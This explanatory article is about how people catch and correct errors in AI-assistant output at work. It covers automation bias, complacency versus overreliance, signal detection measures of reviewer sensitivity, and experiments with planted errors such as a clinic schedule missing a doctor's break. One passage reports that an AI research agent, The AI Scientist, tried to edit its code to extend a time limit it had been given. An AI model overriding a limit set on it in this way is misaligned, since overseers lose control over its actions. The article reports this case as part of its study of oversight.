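# How people catch and correct the errors of AI assistants at work

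## What does it mean to oversee an AI assistant?

AI assistants now draft schedules, messages, reports and decisions in ordinary workplaces, and a person usually has the job of checking the draft before anyone relies on it. Oversight means checking what the assistant produced or did and acting on the results. The person who does this is called the reviewer.

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, built an experiment around a decision at a clinic where an AI assistant books the appointments. A doctor has asked for a short break during the day, but the assistant produces a schedule without it. A coordinator has to decide whether to send that schedule to the doctor and the patient. The coordinator has the doctor's request, and anyone who compares it with the schedule can see the conflict.

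### Three steps that can fail separately

The coordinator has to decide to check the schedule, notice that the break is missing, and respond sensibly. "Human review" therefore involves three steps, though people tend to speak of it as a single safeguard. A reviewer can easily succeed at one step and fail at another, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Suppose the coordinator is on the phone and sends the schedule after a glance. He knows the clinic well, so he would have spotted the gap if he had compared the schedule with the doctor's request, and he could easily have moved the appointment. A course on spotting AI errors would not have changed the outcome, because he never decided to check.

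Now suppose he does check the schedule carefully. He looks for double bookings, wrong names and appointments outside opening hours, and finds none. The mistake is a missing break, which he can't find by checking whether each line is correct. Telling him to be more careful would probably just lead him to reread the same lines. To find the mistake, he would have to start from the request and check that the schedule includes what it asked for.

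Or he sees that the break is missing and sends the schedule anyway, perhaps because he assumes that the doctor withdrew the request, that the assistant had newer information, or that the change isn't his to make. In all three failures the doctor receives a schedule without a break, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to record more than the final decision.

Once he has seen the error, the coordinator can forward the schedule unchanged, correct it himself, reject it, or escalate it by asking someone else (here the doctor or a manager) to review it. Which option is right depends partly on who has the authority to decide. The coordinator may have the authority to move an appointment by ten minutes but not to cancel a doctor's break. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's use of AI at work, treats it as a distinct skill to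 tell which decisions are one's own and which belong to someone else, however confidently the AI offers to make them.

The same paper adds that a test of error-catching must also count how often people leave correct output alone. A coordinator who rejected every schedule would never send out a wrong one, but the clinic would get nothing from its assistant.

The coordinator can carry out these steps only if certain conditions are met. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a calendar. They list four conditions for effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. They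 criticise builders and policymakers for concentrating on intervention by giving users pause buttons and approval prompts, which don't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Similarly, if the clinic coordinator's screen shows the schedule but not the doctor's request, he cannot detect the error however motivated he is.

### Names for the errors and for their causes

Two terms describe the reviewer's mistakes, not the assistant's. A commission error is acting on wrong output from an automated system. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. The coordinator who sends the faulty schedule makes a commission error, even though the assistant's own mistake was to leave something out.

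A slightly different case shows a clear omission error. Suppose the clinic's software usually warns of clashes, but one day a clash arises without a warning. The coordinator, who is used to waiting for the warning, doesn't notice the clash. The two errors are harder to separate when someone reviews a finished AI draft. The reviewer may take the tidy schedule as a sign that every request has been met, and so both act on wrong output and miss a problem that nothing flagged.

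Complacency and overreliance are two reasons such errors happen. Complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, as when a coordinator never opens the doctor's request. Overreliance is following an AI's output when it is wrong, often because the person trusts the AI's judgment over their own. A coordinator who opens the request, sees the break, and concludes that the assistant must have had a reason is overrelying on it.

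Le and Kunz complain that the literature often conflates overreliance with complacency. They attribute overreliance to misplaced trust. People believe the system has superior expertise and defer to it even when they know enough to judge for themselves. They attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks assumes that the system is working and focuses on other things, sometimes while knowing that there could be errors.

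The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Evidence of the assistant's mistakes may correct the coordinator's view if he thinks too highly of it. But if he is short of attention, he may already know that it makes mistakes and lack the time or a reason to check. One such reason is monitoring accountability, the expectation of having to justify to others how one checked the AI's output.

Le and Kunz tested whether complacency and overreliance can be told apart in data. About 240 people played a marketing coordinator reviewing an AI-written email for a fictitious car dealership. The email wrongly extended an online-only SUV offer to the showroom. Participants who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on complacency, by 0.29 of a point for each one-point drop in accountability (standard error 0.04). Accountability was barely related to overreliance (0.05, standard error 0.05),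 so the two questionnaires seem to measure different things.

A cautious reading of this result is that accountability acts mainly on complacency, and that overreliance may separately lead people to accept errors. Le and Kunz go further, concluding that low accountability does not lead people to accept a wrong email by making them overrely on the assistant. But the estimated effects of complacency and overreliance on acceptance were fairly close (0.34 and 0.26 in log-odds, with only complacency statistically significant), and the 95% interval for the difference between the route through complacency and the route through overreliance just included zero. The analysis also related people's ratings to one another, so the relationships may not be causal. In a later experiment by Le and Kunz, about a refund request, people who scored high on overreliance tended to score high on complacency too.

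The word "complacency" is also a problem because it implies blame. Le and Kunz even define it as *intentional* neglect of checking. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued in the early 2000s that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with many instruments to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even a person who divides their attention as well as anyone could will miss something. To call a coordinator complacent, one needs some idea of how much checking the situation called for, not just evidence that they missed an error.

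### Where the ideas come from

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is currently happening, yet the operator has to take over when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same irony now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

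During the 1990s, researchers in aviation and process control tested such worries in experiments. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a simulated flight task steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes failed to catch a fault. The volunteers were poor at noticing those failures when they had all three jobs to do, especially if the automation's reliability stayed constant, but good at it when watching the gauges was their only job. This finding led to the idea that complacency comes from competing demands and not simply from laziness.

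Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who approached the subject from the psychology of decisions, used the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. In a 1999 experiment with Mark Burdick, they had students perform a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to report, while students without it mostly caught them. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, showed otherwise. These results are the standard demonstrations of omission and commission errors, respectively.

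In a 2000 follow-up by the same team, students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. The team traced omission errors to lapses of vigilance. They traced commission errors partly to students not taking the other information into account and partly to their belief that the aid had superior judgement. In today's terms, a single commission error can involve both complacency and overreliance.

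Researchers had typically studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

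The term "abuse" can mean something different in newer work than in older work on automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished use, misuse (relying on automation too much), disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (designers or managers imposing automation without regard for the people affected). Le and Kunz use "AI abuse" to mean excessive reliance by employees, which Parasuraman and Riley would have called misuse.

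### What is different about today's assistants

The aids in those flight simulators signaled an event or recommended an action, and an instrument on the same screen showed whether they were right. Reviewers of AI-written work rarely have such an easy way to check it.

One reason is that the work reads well. Typos and clumsy sentences used to be a rough but useful sign that a draft needed a closer look, but an AI draft may have none of them and still get the facts wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy.

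The output is also open-ended. Two good schedules for the same day can differ in every line, so the coordinator can't check the draft against a single correct answer. He has to know what the schedule was supposed to achieve, including requests that came in by message or in the corridor. Checking a long report or a piece of software this way can mean redoing much of the work.

Some assistants take actions as well. If the clinic's assistant also texts patients their appointment times, the coordinator may not find an error until the texts have gone out, and correcting it then means phoning the patients to apologise. Passi and Singh describe this as a shift from delegating actions to delegating discretion: the user supplies a goal, and the agent decides how to pursue it. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Their example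 is The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past the developers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the run, as it should have. Like the doctor's break, the limit was an explicit instruction, and a person who read only the final results might never learn that the system had tried to change it.

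Agents can also ask for permission as they go, but Mitchell and colleagues report that users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of repeated work with agents, makes the related point that someone can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. In the clinic, this would be a coordinator who opens and approves every schedule without checking it closely.

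### Why institutions depend on it

Companies and lawmakers treat human review as a main safeguard. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", because the system would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that AI systems the Act classes as high-risk be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system.

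Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. An assistant that only books appointments would probably not count as high-risk even then, so the clinic would decide how to oversee it.

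Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the system. But in the 2010 review, instructions did not prevent the bias. For certain biometric identification systems, the Act also requires separate confirmation by at least two competent people, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A second person may well help, though Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. If the safeguard fails, the reviewer's name is still on the approval. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in that position, who are better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm.

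## How is oversight measured?

The clinic's records may show that a coordinator approved a schedule, but not whether he compared it with the doctor's request or would have noticed that the break was missing. Researchers have several ways to find out, and different methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same reviewer.

*Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 programmers working with a coding agent, separates perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to find or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found the error and dealt with it. For the coordinator, perceived oversight would be feeling that he checked the schedule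 properly, behavioural oversight would be opening the doctor's request, and effective oversight would be putting the break back before the schedule goes out.

The programmers did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden bug (92%) but resolved only 28 of the bugs (39%). They were often confident in code where they had missed a bug. Their oversight therefore looks much better when measured by whether they checked than by whether they resolved the bug.

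### Asking people

The cheapest method is a questionnaire. Le and Kunz define willingness to oversee as the extent to which employees are willing to validate AI-generated content before actively using it. In two of their six experiments, one about a refund request and one about the clinic schedule, participants rated their own willingness. The article leaves the questionnaire's wording and response scale to a web appendix, so someone who reads only the article can't easily tell whether a difference of a tenth of a point matters.

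A willingness score records what people say they intend to do. It can reveal reluctance before anything has gone wrong, and an employer can collect it from staff whose work would be hard to test. But Le and Kunz told some participants that they were responsible for verifying the AI's output and would have to justify their decisions. Participants who have just read this can guess which answer is expected when asked if they are willing to verify. They may also answer sincerely but then be too busy to check the output, or check it and not notice what is missing.

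The obvious test is to compare each person's stated willingness with what that person then did. Le and Kunz could have done this, because the same participants also decided whether to accept the refund report or send the schedule. But for those two experiments they report the willingness scores and not the decisions, so the article doesn't show whether the more willing participants let fewer errors through.

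Their other experiments provide some evidence that one self-report measure, the complacency questionnaire, is related to behaviour. When people reviewed social media posts for a clothing shop, those who scored higher on it were more likely to accept the wrong posts, but not the correct ones. This doesn't show that the willingness questionnaire is also related to behaviour.

*Looks Fine to Me* compares self-reported and observed checking more closely, although it asked about checking already done, not willingness to check. After each task, programmers rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. When they rated themselves higher than usual, they tended to have spent longer on the task (r = 0.26) and run the code by hand more often (r = 0.16). These relationships were weak and held only within a person. Programmers who generally gave themselves high ratings were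 not measurably more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones. A manager could perhaps use such ratings to notice that a coordinator is checking less than last month, but ranking coordinators by them would be a mistake.

Researchers can't use reviewers' confidence ratings in place of their results, because a reviewer who has missed an error doesn't know about it and so has no particular reason to feel unsure. His confidence may reflect how tidy the assistant's work looks, or how sure of himself he generally is. Researchers can still compare confidence with results to see whether people who say they are sure are right more often.

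Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach a similar view in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle false answers from AI. They don't accept satisfaction or self-reported confidence as a sufficient substitute for measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately. One of their examples is an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people shopping for a car found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate.

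### Watching them check

Researchers can also log what reviewers do, such as how long they spend, which sources they open, what they test and what they ask, but few do. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Of the 18 studies they list, they mark all as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. When people follow the AI less, researchers therefore often infer that they have become more sceptical, though people can also reject an answer without checking it.

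A log is most useful for finding where a failure occurred. It can show whether the coordinator opened the doctor's request, but not whether he then missed the conflict or noticed it and decided not to act.

Traces are still only indirect evidence, because people can open a document without reading it. Time is also ambiguous, because someone who finds a bug then has to fix it. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the bug. Careful thought can also leave little trace in a log. Programmers typed for a smaller share of the time on tasks where they resolved the bug, and neither eye movements nor smartwatch readings reliably separated success from failure.

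The bigger difficulty is that a log would count five searches for double bookings as five checks, though none of them could reveal the error. Researchers can ask whether a check would have come out differently if the error hadn't been there. Comparing the schedule with the doctor's request would have, while another search for double bookings would have given the same result either way. Someone has to make these judgements case by case, and people don't always agree. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two authors independently classified a sample of what participants had asked and tested, and their labels matched 75% of the time.

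Even so, a trace sometimes changes along with the result. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made an AI's answers seem better. People then asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on the incorrect answers. The drop in questions was a reasonable warning sign, but the researchers could recognise it as one only because they had also measured reliance.

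### Recording what they do with the output

The standard way to measure effective oversight is to plant an error and record whether people accept or reject the output. In the clothing-shop experiment, Le and Kunz showed each participant four AI-written posts. Two were correct, one wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and one promised free shipping on every order when only orders of $50 or more qualified. They call accepting a wrong output a "false confirmation".

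The two correct posts show whether someone rejects everything. The car-dealership experiment had no correct email, so a participant who spotted the mistake would have received the same score as one who distrusted all AI-written email.

A rejection can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the coordinator sends the schedule back because he dislikes the layout. An experimenter who records only the decision will credit him with catching the missing break. She could ask him to point out the error, but it's better to do so after he decides, because asking earlier would tell him that there is one.

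Edits give more detail. Blanchard and colleagues mention an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues that recorded whether people copied the AI's text, added to it, edited it or corrected it. If the coordinator restores the break at the time the doctor asked for, he has almost certainly noticed that it was missing. The number of edits is much less informative, since many edits are a matter of taste and some make things worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that overseers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases. So the experimenter should compare the final version with what the doctor asked for, not just with the AI's draft. She should also record whether people noticed an error separately from whether they fixed it, because in four of the coding tasks programmers recognised the bug but didn't manage to fix it.

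Escalation is the hardest response to score. Gaube and colleagues count it as a form of intervention, alongside correcting an output, halting a process and flagging a case. But a simple count of escalations doesn't distinguish a coordinator who does his job well by asking the doctor a specific question, such as "Do you still want your break?", from one who sends on every schedule with "please check". The second coordinator leaves the checking to someone else, yet he has a perfect catch rate if the experimenter counts every escalated error as caught.

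To tell them apart, she would need some schedules with errors the coordinator may fix himself, some with errors only the doctor can settle, and some with no errors. She could then see whether he escalates the right ones. She would also have to follow what happens next, because an escalated error still gets through if the doctor assumes the coordinator has already checked.

Researchers don't always use the same word for the same measure, which makes results hard to compare. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025), a common definition of overreliance includes adopting a system's output when it is wrong. By that definition, anyone who accepted the faulty car-dealership email overrelied on the AI, whatever the reason. Le and Kunz use the word more narrowly, for misplaced trust, and measure it with a questionnaire. Their "commission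 error propensity" is a score for the tendency to trust wrong output, not a count of commission errors.

### Signal detection theory

An experiment that includes both wrong and correct outputs gives the researcher a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The researcher has to interpret them together, because a reviewer can catch more errors either by being better at seeing them or by flagging more of everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating these two explanations with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people make decisions from uncertain evidence.

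The theory assumes that every schedule gives the coordinator some impression that something is wrong. Wrong schedules give a stronger impression on average, but some correct schedules look worse than some wrong ones. He flags a schedule when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well he can tell wrong schedules from correct ones. Response bias is how readily he reports an error given the evidence he perceives, which depends on where he sets the criterion.

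The usual formulas are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity and c measures response bias. The function z converts a proportion into a standard normal score. This score is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of a bell curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 flags correct schedules as often as wrong ones. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag schedules, and one with a negative c is quick to flag them.

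Now suppose that two reviewers each check the same 100 schedules, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong schedules flagged (of 10) | 6 | 0 |
| Correct schedules flagged (of 90) | 9 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 0% |
| Judgements that are right | 87% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | no finite value |
| Response bias, c | 0.51 | no finite value |

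For Reviewer A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Their difference gives a d′ of about 1.53, and minus half their sum gives a c of about 0.51. He can tell wrong schedules from correct ones fairly well and is somewhat reluctant to flag a schedule.

Reviewer B approves every schedule and is still right more often than A. When errors are this rare, overall accuracy is a bad measure of oversight, because nine-tenths of it depends on leaving correct schedules alone and only one-tenth on catching wrong ones. If only one schedule in 100 were wrong, B would be right 99% of the time without reading any of them.

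Accuracy is also a bad target, because an employer who rewarded it would encourage A to let more errors through. At the same sensitivity, A would be right most often if he flagged less, raising c to about 1.43. He would then be right about 91% of the time but catch only a quarter of the errors.

*Lessons lost the watching*, a review of research on vigilance, describes how the theory derives the best threshold from how often signals occur, the value of correct responses, and the harm done by misses and false alarms. A's threshold is the best one if a missed error is about four times as bad as a needless flag, assuming, as the formulas do, that the impressions from wrong and correct schedules are equally spread out. If a missed break means a day of rearranged appointments and a needless flag takes a minute to recheck, he should probably flag more.

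B's values are missing because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to count zero flags as half a flag. With 10 wrong schedules and 90 correct ones, this would give B a catch rate of 5%, a false alarm rate of about 0.6% and a respectable d′ of about 0.9, even though he never flagged anything. His record contains no evidence about his sensitivity, because he may have noticed all ten errors without flagging them.

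If B had rated every schedule from "certainly fine" to "certainly wrong", the researcher could see whether he rated the wrong ones closer to "certainly wrong" than the correct ones, even though he approved them all. A general rating of confidence in his work would not allow this comparison.

The distinction between sensitivity and bias matters most when someone tests a remedy. Suppose a warning on the screen raises A's catch rate from 60% to 75%. If his false alarm rate stays at 10%, his d′ rises to about 1.96 and he has become better at telling wrong schedules from correct ones. If his false alarm rate rises to about 19%, his d′ hasn't changed and the warning has only made him flag more schedules. That might still be worthwhile, but the clinic would have to do more needless checks. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) applies the same framework to lapses of vigilance, where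 a falling catch rate can reflect lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies but describe only one in these terms, a quiz experiment by Pak and colleagues in which a chatbot mixed false answers with correct ones.

One reason may be that the method needs a lot of data. A reviewer who catches six errors out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Participants in Le and Kunz's experiments saw one or two wrong outputs each, far too few to estimate any one person's sensitivity. An experimenter can plant more errors, but reviewers who keep finding errors will probably start to expect them, and the task will look less like ordinary work.

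The researcher also has to know which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score the reviewer. Office work has milder versions of the same problem. If the doctor asked for "a short break" and the schedule gives her five minutes, two experimenters might disagree about whether the coordinator should flag it.

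### From caught errors to avoided harm

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, a more demanding standard than the binary measure in *Looks Fine to Me*. A catch rate counts a misspelled name the same as an appointment booked for the wrong patient, so it doesn't show whether Reviewer A's four missed errors were all trivial or included the only serious one.

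The result of oversight also depends on what the person does after flagging an output. Gaube and colleagues describe the most ambitious form of oversight as synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. If A repairs the six wrong schedules he caught and, on a second look, leaves the nine correct ones he flagged unchanged, four of the AI's 10 wrong schedules remain. If he also changes those nine and makes them wrong, the clinic ends up with 13 wrong schedules, three more than if he had not checked them. His d′ is 1.53 in both cases because it depends only on which schedules he flagged.

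Few organisations are likely to measure any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. The clinic could complete a checklist in an afternoon by confirming that the coordinator has had training and that his screen has a reject button. To measure his catch rate, it would have to mix faulty schedules in with the real ones for weeks and make sure that none he missed reached a patient.

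## Do people send out an AI-made schedule that contains a mistake?

Le and Kunz asked about 250 people to decide whether to send the clinic's faulty schedule, but they don't report how many sent it. Three of their other five experiments give enough detail to estimate roughly how many participants accepted a wrong output. The share ranged from about a third to about 85%, depending on the error.

In each of the six experiments, which had 1,370 participants in total, people first read the correct information for a task and a message about how accountable they would be for checking the AI's work. They then reviewed AI output that contained at least one planted error.

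### The clinic experiment

Participants played service coordinators at a clinic called Healthy Life. Le and Kunz varied two parts of what they read, which produced four groups.

One part concerned monitoring accountability. Participants in the high-accountability groups read that they were responsible for thoroughly verifying everything the AI produced, that a manager would review it, and that they would have to justify their decisions before the work went out. Those in the low-accountability groups read that they only had to do a basic check and that the work could go out without a manager seeing it.

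The other part concerned teamwork. Some participants read that their work depended on the team's input and was closely tied to the clinic's workflow, and that errors could disrupt the team's operations. The rest read that they would work independently, using only the information in the system, and that errors would have minimal impact.

Participants' ratings suggest that they took in the messages. On average, they rated their accountability at 6.04 in the high groups and 3.66 in the low groups, and their dependence on others at 5.56 in the high groups and 3.62 in the low groups.

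Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent, by 0.14 of a point for each one-point drop in accountability (standard error 0.04). More complacent participants were in turn less willing to oversee the assistant, by 0.11 of a point for each point of complacency (standard error 0.05). This second relationship was clear only among people who had read that they worked in a team (the interdependent condition), who were 0.21 of a point less willing for each point of complacency (95% interval 0.07 to 0.35). In the independent condition, people were 0.05 of a point more willing for each point of complacency, but the interval ran from 0.08 less willing to 0.18 more willing.

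The published regressions imply a standard deviation of about 1 point for willingness to oversee the AI and 1.3 for complacency. In the interdependent condition, someone one standard deviation more complacent than average was therefore a little over a quarter of a standard deviation less willing to oversee the AI, which is a modest difference.

The accountability message would have changed willingness even less by this route. It moved people's ratings of accountability by 2.4 points. In the interdependent condition, where the link was strongest, each of those points corresponded to 0.14 of a point of complacency, and each point of complacency to 0.21 of a point of willingness. The low-accountability message would therefore lower willingness by about 0.07 of a point in that condition. Across the whole experiment, the estimated effect through complacency was −0.01 of a point of willingness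 per point of accountability, with an interval from −0.04 to just above zero.

### Teamwork or higher stakes?

Le and Kunz attribute the difference between the two conditions to diffusion of responsibility. A coordinator in a team who is already inclined to skip the check can assume that a colleague will catch any mistake, while one working alone cannot. In a guest article for SERVSIG, a website about research on services, Kunz and Le call this the "Team Trap" and write that people were even less willing to oversee AI content when tasks were interdependent.

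The published results don't show that decline. At an average level of complacency, participants in the interdependent condition were 0.06 of a point more willing to oversee the AI than those in the independent condition (standard error 0.12), which amounts to no difference. The difference between conditions depended on how complacent people were. Those one standard deviation below average in complacency were about 0.4 of a point more willing in the interdependent condition than in the independent one, while those one standard deviation above average were about 0.3 of a point less willing.

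Another explanation for the pattern is that the two texts differed in stakes as well as teamwork. People in the interdependent condition read that errors could disrupt operations, and people in the independent condition read that errors hardly mattered. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, argues that because checking takes time, a worker should stop once the chance of an error falls below some threshold, and that this threshold is higher when less is at stake. Even a worker with an accurate idea of how often the AI errs would check little if an error did little harm.

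In the clinic, this means careful coordinators in the independent condition had just read a good reason not to check, so they would behave much like the careless ones. In the interdependent condition, the careful coordinators had a reason to check and may have acted on it, while the careless ones did not. That would produce the result even if no one expected a colleague to catch the error. Both explanations could also be true. Higher stakes could make coordinators more willing to check while shared responsibility makes them less willing, which might be why the average barely moved. Separating the two explanations would require a team whose errors hardly matter and a lone coordinator whose errors are serious, and the experiment had neither.

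An older experiment tested whether having a partner changed what people did, rather than what they said they were willing to do. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight task. An automated aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions. Although the students knew that their other instruments were always right, on average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

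So having a second person neither helped nor hurt. But the roles in the pairs were unequal. Both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to do. A clinic where one person drafts the schedule, a second checks it and a third sends it could divide responsibility further.

### How often people accepted the errors

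The other tasks came from retail and marketing. The table lists all six, with rounded participant numbers and acceptance rates where they can be estimated.

| Task | Participants | What the AI got wrong | Accepted by (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts for a clothing shop | 200 | Said the shop was open around the clock | About a third |
| (same participants) | | Promised free shipping on every order | About 85% |
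| Customer feedback report | 160 | Said customers liked the colour options, which no review mentioned | About half |
| Promotional email for a car dealership | 240 | Extended an online-only offer to the showroom | More than 80% |
| Refund request | 280 | Left out that the charger was missing | Not reported |
| Clinic schedule | 250 | Left out the doctor's break | Not reported |
| Warranty claim | 240 | Blamed the customer's home power supply for the fault | Not reported |

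Le and Kunz don't publish acceptance rates, but their regression results allow rough estimates. For each analysis of people's decisions, they give two versions of R², a measure of how well the analysis accounts for the results. The ratio between the two depends only on how evenly people split between accepting and rejecting, and the regression coefficients show which was more common. Although the estimates are rough, both kinds of evidence agree.

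The two clothing-shop posts are the most interesting comparison because the same people judged both. Most of them rejected the post about opening hours, which contradicted a timetable they had just read. Hardly any rejected the free-shipping post, whose only error was leaving out that orders had to be over $50. They accepted it about as often as the two correct posts, so they apparently couldn't tell it from a correct one.

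The participants and the instructions were the same for both posts, so a general lack of care can't explain the difference. Many people probably did read the free-shipping post but compared it with a loose memory of the brief ("they offer free shipping") and found that it matched. The clinic's missing break may be even harder to notice, since nothing in the schedule would remind the coordinator of it. But this is a guess, because Le and Kunz did not report the share for the schedule.

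### From low accountability to accepted errors

The theory behind all six experiments is that people who expect to have to justify their checking criticise their own work in advance to avoid embarrassment. Without that expectation, they turn their attention to something else. Le and Kunz therefore propose that low monitoring accountability makes people complacent, which leads them to accept errors.

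The estimated strength of the chain from lower felt accountability, through complacency, to accepting faulty work is the product of its two links. Among the people who reviewed the customer feedback report, each one-point drop in felt accountability went with 0.20 of a point more complacency. Each point of complacency raised the log-odds of accepting the faulty report by 0.53, which multiplied the odds by about 1.7. The product of the two links is 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.25. The corresponding products were 0.16 and 0.14 for the two wrong posts and 0.10 for the dealership email, and none of the intervals included zero.

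In the clothing-shop experiment, scores on the complacency questionnaire were related only to accepting the wrong posts, so they probably don't just reflect a tendency to click "accept" to finish sooner.

The product counts only the influence of accountability that passes through complacency, so it can be clearly above zero even when people who feel less accountable do not accept more errors overall. Adding the influence that accountability has by other routes gives a rough total. For the feedback report, a one-point drop in felt accountability raised the log-odds of acceptance by a total of only about 0.03, or about 0.2 when the analysis allowed for participants' readiness to use AI and their work experience. For the free-shipping post, the total was about −0.14, so people who felt less accountable were, if anything, slightly less likely to accept the error. These totals are imprecise, but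 they give a manager little reason to expect that making people feel accountable would stop many errors.

The results on willingness to oversee have a similar problem. In the refund experiment, each one-point drop in felt accountability was associated with a direct drop of 0.13 points in willingness and a further drop of about 0.02 points through complacency. Complacency therefore accounts for a small part of the relationship. Some of the rest may come from participants giving the answer they thought was expected.

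### Is it really complacency and not overreliance?

The main evidence that the chain runs through complacency rather than overreliance comes from the dealership experiment, where felt accountability was related to complacency but hardly at all to overreliance. The distinction looks less clear in the other experiments.

In the clinic, the relationship between complacency and willingness to check the assistant shrank from −0.11 to −0.07 when Le and Kunz controlled for overreliance, and it was no longer statistically significant. Overreliance was related to willingness at −0.10. On average, coordinators who believed the assistant knew better were less willing to check it, and it's not clear that complacency added anything, except in the interdependent condition. In the refund experiment, complacency had the stronger relationship with willingness, at −0.14, compared with −0.04 for overreliance.

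In the clinic data, overreliance predicted coordinators' complacency better than felt accountability did. Felt accountability alone explained 4% of the variation in complacency, and adding overreliance to the analysis raised that to 15%. These results count against Kunz and Le's claim that complacency comes mainly from a lack of accountability for monitoring and not from overconfidence in AI. The questionnaires for complacency and overreliance may ask overlapping questions, which would inflate the connection between the two, but then they would also be poorly suited to showing that complacency and overreliance are separate.

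The results for the feedback report were similar. Participants' readiness to use AI was unrelated to their complacency, and Le and Kunz conclude that structural choices such as accountability matter more than individual differences. But each extra point of readiness roughly doubled the odds that a participant accepted the faulty report, about as much as an extra point of complacency did in the same analysis. An employer who picked the most AI-ready staff as reviewers might get the people least likely to reject a mistake.

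### Workload and complexity

In the refund experiment, participants played a customer service representative at an electronics retailer. A customer had reported a missing charger, but the AI's report for the finance department didn't mention it. Le and Kunz varied complexity by giving participants more or less detail about the five-step refund procedure. They varied workload by telling participants they had either several urgent tasks waiting or only a few requests and no pressing deadlines.

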